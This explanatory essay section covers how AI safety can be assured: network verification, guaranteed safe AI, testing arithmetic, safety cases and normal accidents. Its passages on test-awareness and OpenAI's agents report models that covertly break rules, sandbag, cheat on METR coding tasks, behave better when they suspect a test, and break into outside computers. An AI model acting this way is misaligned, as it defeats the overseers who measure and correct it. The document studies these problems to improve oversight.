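| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 was the largest network, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems. Each problem was to determine whether limited changes to one photograph could alter its label. Some problems allowed only a single pixel to change, while others allowed changes to every pixel. Many units stay active or stay inactive under all the allowed changes, so the program has far fewer cases to consider than the number of parameters suggests. The proofs cover only 18 small sets of altered photographs, so they do not show that VGG16 recognises objects correctly in general.

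The vision transformers were harder to verify, although they are nearly two thousand times smaller. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, and linear formulas describe such products poorly. The test's designers had already shortened and narrowed these transformers to ease verification, and had removed the images for which a simple method could find a proof. The 61.5% success rate therefore applies to the harder images, with a time limit of 100 seconds each.

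The traffic-sign networks show that high accuracy does not guarantee safety against changes to an image. The most accurate of the three recognises over 96% of German signs in an ordinary test. But in 36 of the 45 problems, α,β-CROWN found a permitted change to the image that broke the specification. No program in the competition proved any of the three networks safe against such changes, even around a single image.

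Engineers can train a network so that its behaviour is easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small photographs into ten categories, a task on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. One of them classified 84% of the test photographs correctly. For 66% of the test photographs, the label was correct and a program could prove that it would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. When researchers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were about 57% and 35%. A drone's detector trained this way would mislabel many more objects than an ordinary one.

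Frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems, are far larger than any network in the competition. Aguirre says modern networks have billions or trillions of parameters. A model with a trillion would be about 7,000 times as large as VGG16 and 13 million times as large as the bigger of the two vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verification method to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method confirmed for 54% of 50 samples that the model's choice of next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the text changed within one small radius. After the researchers increased a safety factor to remove false confirmations, the figure was 40%.

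People want to know whether a chatbot will ever help someone make a weapon. A proof that its next word stays the same under tiny numerical changes doesn't answer that, even if a much faster program could produce one. Current tools therefore cannot supply the guarantees that Aguirre demands for the most capable systems.

### Can a verifier be wrong?

Verification programs can themselves contain bugs. The organisers of VNN-COMP deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award only 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. One program gave 955, largely because of a last-minute fault in how it wrote out its counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Some mistakes can go unnoticed, since for most problems nobody knows the right answer beforehand. If a program wrongly declares a network safe, the organisers find out only if another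 program produces a counterexample.

On the vision transformer problems, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200, far more than the competition's winner. The test's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the test may not expose false proofs. A program that printed "safe" every time might therefore have achieved the same score. ACT may use a better method, but the competition result doesn't establish this.

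Rounding causes another difficulty. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer stores numbers to a limited precision, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. A network that narrowly satisfies a specification in exact arithmetic might violate it on a particular chip. Engineers can allow for this by proving a slightly stronger property than they need. As a long-term remedy for bugs, Ladner and colleagues want verification programs to write out each proof in a form that separate, simpler software can check.

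### From outputs to outcomes

A proof about a network's output is useful when people can tell from the output alone whether it is acceptable, but more often they care about what the output causes. One of the competition's networks steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Nobody can list all the images the camera might record, so researchers attached a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine of the programs solved all 60 problems for the combined network. Their proofs apply to the real aircraft only if its camera records images like the generated ones, which it might not do if there is a puddle or an unusual shadow.

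The image generator is a simple world model, one of the three components of guaranteed safe AI, the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

- World models run from level 0 to level 5. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect, such as the image generator, is at level 1. At level 3, human experts have checked the whole model, and at level 4 somebody has proved that it agrees with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world.
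- Safety specifications run from level 0 to level 7. Judgements by a panel of people are at level 1, handwritten rules for a few limited properties at level 3, and a complete description of everything people might want at level 7.
- Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Informal tests are at level 1. A proven limit on the probability of failure is at level 9, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where testers can calculate how much of the range of possible cases they have not yet covered.

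Their example of an autonomous car shows how the components fit together. The specification is a ranked set of rules about safety and lawful driving. The world model describes the car's other parts, the road, the weather and how drivers and pedestrians may behave. Engineers then try to prove that the car follows the rules in every situation the model allows. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions hold. If one fails, for example because snow covers the lane markings, a backup system takes over with a shorter list of rules, such as stopping without hitting anyone.

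In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, began funding the scheme through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help experts write world models and specifications and would let another system act only after checking it against them. ARIA wanted to try this first in limited fields such as managing electricity grids, where engineers already have good mathematical models.

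### If the world model is wrong

A guarantee can hold despite some errors in the world model if the model allows for a range of possibilities. Suppose a delivery robot needs one second to stop and travels one metre in that time. Its designers cannot predict where a pedestrian will walk, so they assume only that she moves in any direction at no more than three metres per second. If she walks straight at the robot at that speed, the gap shrinks by four metres before the robot stops. A robot that always brakes when someone comes within four metres will therefore stop before anyone can reach it. The proof holds for every pedestrian who stays below the speed limit, whatever else she does.

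The proof doesn't cover someone who runs at five metres per second. The robot may still avoid her, but nobody has proved that it will. The designers could assume that speed and have the robot brake when someone is six metres away, but on a busy pavement it might then hardly move. Conservative models make guarantees more reliable but machines less useful, so designers need to know which unlikely events are worth covering.

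Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to include a measure of its own uncertainty. Their calculation for a model that may be wrong at each step, described earlier, converts a probability of error into a level of confidence in the guarantee, but somebody has to estimate that probability. Engineers can do this for a brake by measuring thousands of stops. There may be no similar cases to count for a new type of AI system that changes how people around it behave. The probability would then be a guess, and the level of confidence calculated from it would be no more reliable.

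### Harm and the things people leave out

Critics object that people cannot write down what they mean by safety. Dalrymple and colleagues take this objection seriously and give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and on many facts about the world, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. The designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network, which nobody has. Learning the specification from examples of what people approve of doesn't solve the problem either, because many different rules fit the same examples.

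Proponents of proving AI systems safe mainly suggest starting with narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, that AI chips work only in a permitted area, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain dangerous sequences. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole machine when its parts are too hard to specify. For example, engineers cannot state exactly what a car's camera software must recognise, but they can define a collision and require that the car not hit anyone. The car's designers would still have to show that errors by the camera software cannot cause a collision, perhaps by adding radar.

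Proofs of narrow properties are useful but leave gaps. A proof about the DNA synthesiser covers only the sequences on its list, so someone could design a new pathogen that isn't on it. One test in VNN-COMP has a similar gap. It uses small networks that sort sentences, for instance to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The designers turned each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers, drew a box around them, and asked whether the network gave the same answer everywhere in the box. A proof covers every point in the box, but a user can ask the question in words that fall outside it. Even inside the boxes, the winning program found points where the network's answer changed in 662 of 1,080 cases.

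### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson raised a broader objection in a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety. Mathematical proofs are about symbols, and people can apply them to the physical world only through models and measurements. Dickson argued that the threats people fear most from AI, such as engineered diseases, involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, he argued, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. To prove that a molecule is harmless to everyone, for example, a scientist would need to know how it acts in people with different genes, illnesses and medicines.

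Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They accept that knowing the laws of physics is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. Where they cannot predict something, they would use a conservative model, such as the one for the robot and the pedestrian. They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans. If the world is predictable enough for such plans, they argue, people should be able to build good enough models of it.

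The last argument is weaker than it looks, because causing damage usually takes less knowledge than ruling it out. An AI system might find one disease that spreads without having a model that covers every disease. It could also plan well using an internal model that no person can read, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves suspect that a model of human behaviour could not be both accurate and easy to interpret. Conservative models avoid the problem where a simple limit, such as a maximum speed, is enough, but nobody has proposed a comparable limit for the effects of a conversation.

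### What the proof of seL4 assumes

A proof can achieve a lot for conventional software when the specification is clear. An operating system's kernel is the central program that divides a computer's memory among other programs and keeps them from interfering with each other. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that seL4, a kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, does exactly what its specification requires. Testing had found 16 defects, and work on the proof found another 144.

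The proof has also been useful in practice. In a project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave a team of professional hackers control of one of the less important programs on board. The hackers could not use that program to break into the software that flew the aircraft. On the reconnaissance drone, a kernel like seL4 could prevent a compromised image detector from interfering with the recall button, even though nobody can prove that the detector's labels are right.

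The 2009 proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the processor, the compiler and some low-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. A further proof showed that the kernel stops one program from reading another's secrets, but it did not cover information that leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in common processors that let a program work out secret data from tiny differences in how long operations take. The seL4 proofs remained mathematically correct but gave no protection against these attacks.

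Attackers have found other routes through hardware. In a method called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory cells so fast that electrical interference changes the data in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents then no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs down to the chips themselves, with sensors that detect tampering. This would replace assumptions about software with assumptions about physics, which are harder for an attacker to violate, but the proofs would still depend on the factory having built each chip as designed.

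### Proofs written by machines

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, so few companies would pay for one like it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to make such proofs much cheaper. They suggest training a system that only writes proofs and has no contact with the world except through a proof checker. People wouldn't need to trust the system or understand its proofs, because a checker of a few hundred lines of code can confirm each step. This is their most convincing reply, since finding a proof is much harder than checking it.

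The 2026 competition offers some evidence that AI can already do skilled work of this kind. Vibecheck, the verifier that came second, solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no answer counted as wrong. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. But nobody has proved Vibecheck itself correct, so it does not yet show that AI can produce the fully checked proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind.

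Making proofs easier to produce would also make it more important to read what they prove. Crogan complained that illustrations of robot swarms showed landscapes without villages or farmers. If a world model had the same omission, an AI system could easily prove that a swarm never harms a civilian, and the checker would accept every step. People who know the place and the task would have to notice that the model contains no civilians, and faster proof-writing wouldn't speed up that work.

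Engineers can also verify the conventional software that carries out an AI agent's actions. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for one small framework. The approach works only if the agent has no other way to affect the outside world.

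## How much assurance can testing before deployment give?

Since nobody can yet prove much about the largest networks, their developers rely mainly on tests. Tests can show that a system doesn't fail often. Ruling out rarer failures takes more trials, and ruling out the rarest would take far more than anyone can run.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, testers can work out how high p could be before the run would be very surprising. They usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

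1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an AI agent completes 3,000 tasks without deleting a customer's files, testers can be 95% confident that it deletes them on fewer than one task in a thousand. They need 30,000 such tasks to be equally confident that the rate is below one in ten thousand.

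In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

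That is the best case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, engineers would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, to measure that rate to within 20%. The same hundred cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. About 4 million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

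Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, is more optimistic. He calculated from crash data that fleets in the United States and China need only millions of miles to validate a goal of no fatal crashes with 95% confidence, though a fleet in Sweden, where roads are safer, would need 1.9 billion. But drivers with the American fatality rate have about a 95% chance of covering 5 million miles without killing anyone, so an estimate like Young's must depend on something besides a record without deaths.

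The target for airliners is stricter still, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still take 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even meeting this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

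Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure, and these systems are so expensive that testers rarely have more than ten.

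### Can engineers get around the arithmetic?

Engineers fix the faults they find in testing, so a program improves as testing continues. The improvement slows over time because the faults that cause the most failures usually appear first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

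Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence predicted. Some inputs are difficult for everybody, and two tank detectors that learned from the same photographs would probably fail on some of the same images too.

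Computers are now fast enough to simulate much longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that this had helped. But testers then have to trust both the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is correct. If the simulator doesn't include snow, even a billion hours of simulated testing won't show how a detector behaves in snow.

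Engineers can also start with some confidence in a design and use tests to add to it. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who starts with no idea how reliable a system is, and then sees it run for t hours without a failure, should give it only an even chance of lasting another t hours. That person would have to see a billion hours without a failure before giving the system an even chance of a billion more. A better-informed observer may need fewer hours, but needs evidence for their initial confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message that a researcher in this field sent to a safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025, makes the same point about self-driving cars. It says that because nobody builds these cars without precautions, it is reasonable to ask how much test driving adds to earlier confidence, but that strong claims remain hard to support.

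None of this sets one limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that readers had attributed to them a fixed limit they never proposed, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. A program that shuts down a reactor may be a few lines long, and engineers can examine it in ways that are impossible for air traffic control software.

### Assumptions that learned systems break

The rule of three requires independent trials, test conditions that match later use, and a system that does not change. Even conventional software meets these requirements only roughly, and learned systems often meet none of them.

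Suppose the reconnaissance drone films for ten minutes at 30 frames per second and labels all 18,000 frames correctly. If the frames were independent trials, the rule would put the 95% limit on its error rate at one frame in 6,000. But each frame is almost the same as the one before, and errors may depend mostly on the weather and the terrain. In that case, the flight is closer to one trial than to 18,000. After a single success, the 95% limit on the failure rate is 95%, so the flight would give almost no assurance.

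Conditions also change, as they did when the Pentagon's image software had to analyze images of snowy terrain in Ukraine. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. For a general-purpose chatbot, the environment includes anything anyone may type.

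The average failure rate is also a poor guide to the risk from hostile users. Suppose one request in ten million gets past a chatbot's safeguards. Testers who send a million random requests will probably find none, but someone who deliberately searches for such requests needs to find only one, and can then reuse it or post it online.

Updates also weaken the evidence. If a company changes its cars' software every month, a hundred cars driving continuously cover only about 1.8 million miles with each version. A month without a death would show only that the new version's fatality rate is below about 150 times the human rate. Engineers carry over some confidence from the old version, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the program for a long time. Engineers can at least see which lines changed in conventional software,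 whereas retraining a network may change every weight slightly.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models create a further problem because some can detect when they are being tested and behave differently when they do. More trials don't help. If a model misbehaves once in a thousand times when it detects a test and once in twenty times otherwise, a million tests that it detects will measure the first rate precisely but provide no information about the second.

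The best-known evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI for deception. The study measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI trained a version of its model o3 to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% in the original model to 0.4% in the trained version.

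The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, so the researchers varied how much of this reasoning occurred. Models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, and more when they didn't. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests. The training may still have worked, but the fall to 0.4% is not a reliable measure of its effect.

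Later system cards, the reports that companies publish on new models, describe the same difficulty. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model said it suspected it was being tested. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, and the model voiced this suspicion so often in early tests that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

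Even a test of ability can be hard to interpret. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the length of task the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the test rules more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

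| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI. OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card that the model sometimes cheats, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

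A model can cheat without recognising that it is being tested, but METR also saw plenty of reasoning about the test environment. METR was reassured that the bad behaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. That inference is sensible for GPT-5.6 Sol, but if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have become better behaved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders can't tell which from a conventional evaluation before deployment, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

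METR also warned the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

### How airliners fly without the demonstration

Regulators certify airliners without requiring anyone to test the software for 342,000 years. The industry's certification standard, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, sets no numerical limit for software errors because no available method could justify enough confidence in one. It calls for good development practice and documentation instead. *Design for Validation* recounts that when Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on computers to fly, the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

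Aviation makes up for this in several ways. Designers change as little as possible from one trusted aircraft to the next, so that experience with the old one still applies. They prefer simple designs and duplicate hardware that might wear out. They isolate critical functions, so that a fault in the entertainment system can't reach the flight controls. After an accident, investigators publish what went wrong, and airlines and manufacturers change their procedures.

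British nuclear regulators went further in the early 1990s. Their guidance told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, it needed another safety system, preferably one that worked differently.

Operating experience then provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot, but it accumulates very slowly and still falls short of the official target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If a type of aircraft flew 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the rule of three would support an upper limit of three failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target. Confidence that the aircraft meets the target therefore depends partly on trust in the design. A good record can also end suddenly. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime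 a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Developers of frontier models can copy the separation of functions and the habit of investigating failures, but they can't easily copy gradual design. They compete to make each model more capable than the last, and a model that can do new things can also fail in new ways, so experience with its predecessor is less useful for predicting how it will behave.

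### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best example of a learned system that has built up a safety record in public. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock could find only about 1.3 million autonomous miles driven by Google's test fleet, with 11 crashes. That was too few miles to compare the cars with human drivers on injuries or deaths. Google's project became the company Waymo, which first carried passengers in a few areas and gradually added more.

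In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's cars with human drivers in the same areas. Over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with nobody behind the wheel, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

This is strong evidence that a company can make a learned system safer than people at a dangerous everyday task. The researchers worked for Waymo, but others can check the comparison because American regulators require reports of such crashes. The evidence on deaths is weaker because, at the national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles and would have a 54% chance of causing none. The results also apply only to the cities and weather in which the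 cars drove, and they cover several versions of the system because Waymo kept updating its software.

Safety is easier to assure in a self-driving car than in a chatbot, because people agree fairly well on what a crash is, almost every serious crash leaves a record, and the car can often stop when its software can't interpret a situation. A chatbot can give harmful advice that no one reports, and there is no reliable figure for how often humans give such advice to compare it with.

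### Releasing a system in stages

Waymo's approach is a form of staged release, in which the developer gives a few people access under close supervision, watches for failures, and admits more people only if the results are good. Companies now combine staged release with testing at several points. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that leading companies' policies typically provide for evaluations during training, before deployment, and after deployment.

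OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how this worked for a model it had trained for long tasks. A limited group of employees used the model and found failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and began to monitor the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access. The early stage worked as intended, since employees found the problem before the public did. The episode also confirms that a model can pass a company's tests and still do something its developers had not thought to test.

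The rule of three helps show how quickly a developer can safely expand an agent's use. If an agent handles 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, so another 100,000 tasks might produce around 30 failures. A company can pay for 30 wrongly booked flights and learn from them. But if each failure could shut down a hospital, the company should make the next stage much smaller or not give the agent access to hospital systems.

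Monitoring has limits too. A monitor has to recognise the failure, and someone has to react before the damage spreads. Wiener worried that people would react too slowly to fast machines. Monitoring also works poorly against rare disasters that give no warning, since a developer may learn very little about them from even a thousand small failures.

### An argument before training continues

A safety case can make better use of limited tests by combining them with other evidence. Suppose a company wants to claim that its agent deletes customers' files less than once in a million tasks. Tests alone would take 3 million tasks without a failure. The company could instead run 3,000 ordinary tasks to show that the agent tries to delete files in fewer than one in a thousand tasks. It could then make 3,000 attempts to delete files and, if a separate permission system stops them all, conclude that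 the system misses fewer than one in a thousand. Multiplying the two limits gives about one in a million after 6,000 trials.

The saving depends on the assumption that the 3,000 attempts resemble the ones the agent would make in practice, and the argument has to state this. If the testers used clumsy attempts and the agent makes clever ones, the permission system may fail much more often than the testers think. A reviewer can find this assumption in the safety case and ask for a harder test, but couldn't find it in a simple list of passed tests.

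On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

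The proposal came after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test that summer. In August OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the new guidelines ask developers to keep unalterable records of agents' activity, watch for dangerous actions as they happen, and track how often models recognise tests, with a threshold that would block further progress. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers would review each argument, any of whom could veto the training. If nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically.

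This answers part of the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. A veto and an automatic pause can also stop training, which a report alone cannot do. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company, and the managers with the veto work for the company that wants to finish the training. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case also had procedures and an independent adviser. The proposal would be more convincing if outsiders could inspect the evidence and publish their objections without the company's approval.

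### When is "before deployment"?

Checking a system before deployment assumes that there is a clear moment when the product is finished and released. That is nearly true of an aircraft, but an AI agent may already be using tools and reaching other computers during training, and its developers will keep changing it after release. A single check between training and release therefore comes too late to prevent some failures during training, and it can't catch those that later changes introduce.

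Tests before release are still necessary. They can find common failures with little effort, and a system that fails them should not be released. But they can't show that a complex learned system will almost never cause a catastrophe. A company that claims this needs other support, such as a formal proof about a simple part or a physical limit on what the system can do.

Littlewood and Strigini saw three honest choices when nobody can show in advance that a system meets its safety requirement. People can deploy it with limited confidence, not deploy it, or set a less demanding requirement for its first years of use. They regarded the last as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise as a technical result. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommended regulations that change as evidence comes in. A city can admit a hundred driverless cars on these terms because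 it can remove them after a bad crash. If a single failure would be irreversible, nobody can safely gather the experience that would support confidence, and limited confidence may not be enough to justify deployment.

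## Why do complex systems fail in ways nobody foresaw?

Testers can try only the situations they think of, and many serious accidents have come from combinations that nobody tried. Since the 1980s sociologists have disagreed about whether a well-run organisation can prevent such accidents or only make them rarer. Their evidence came from reactors, warships and nuclear weapons. AI companies supplied new evidence in 2026, when agents being tested broke into the computers of outside organisations.

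### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the pumps' valves closed after maintenance, and a paper tag hid one of the warning lights. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened and stuck open. The operators thought it had closed because of an indicator in the control room, but the indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They also concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

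Each fault was minor. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that two properties of the plant turned them into a disaster. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see directly. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving people little time or slack to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department rarely harms another before someone fixes it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow concluded that such a system will have an accident sooner or later. He called these accidents normal, even though they may be rare, because they follow from how the system is built. Virilio thought every invention brings its own accident, whereas Perrow tried to identify the systems in which good management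 could not prevent one.

Simple counting supports him. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts and 161,700 groups of three. One with 1,000 parts has over 166 million groups of three. Most of these combinations never matter, but engineers have to choose which ones to examine.

Safeguards also add parts that can fail. In 1966 the Fermi reactor near Detroit partly melted after a piece of metal came loose and blocked the coolant. The piece belonged to a safety feature that the designers had added late.

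The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so an analyst can always find plenty of both after an accident. He also doubted that Three Mile Island fitted the theory. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the cooling before they noticed it was open. An engineer at the manufacturer foresaw much of the accident and urged his company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

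### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, that have few accidents despite doing dangerous and complicated work. Perrow had argued that a complex system needs operators who are free to investigate, while a tightly coupled one needs strict obedience, and that no organisation can have both. The Berkeley group found that carrier crews switched between the two. Orders came down the ranks in routine work, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. Even the most junior sailor could stop a landing by reporting a hazard on the deck.

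Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, described the habits behind such records. People in these organisations treat small errors as possible signs of larger ones and distrust simple explanations. In one story that he and his colleagues retold, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. The crew sent planes already in the air to bases on shore until someone found the tool. The next day, the sailor's superiors commended him at a ceremony.

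The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected this case to favour the high-reliability theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent accidents. No accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion, but he found many near misses in the archives, including some triggered by safeguards.

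During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin signalled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

In another case, the air force kept a bomber near its radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that if communications failed, the crew could report whether the station had survived. In January 1968 the bomber, carrying four hydrogen bombs, crashed a few miles from the station. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion there would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

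Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, partly because officers had reasons to hide mistakes instead of learning from them. La Porte replied that his group had described what unusually reliable organisations do and had never claimed that such organisations could avoid all accidents. Forty-five years without an accidental nuclear explosion is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance was below about one in 15.

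### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system that classifies approaching objects and can fire at them automatically or with an operator's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both men on board.

The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes. The software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria covered missiles from around the world and were broader than the Iraqi threat required. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little contact with headquarters. They saw a symbol for a missile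 that seemed to be coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but little about recognising false alarms.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, later wrote that operational tests before the war had revealed classification errors that the Army never properly resolved.

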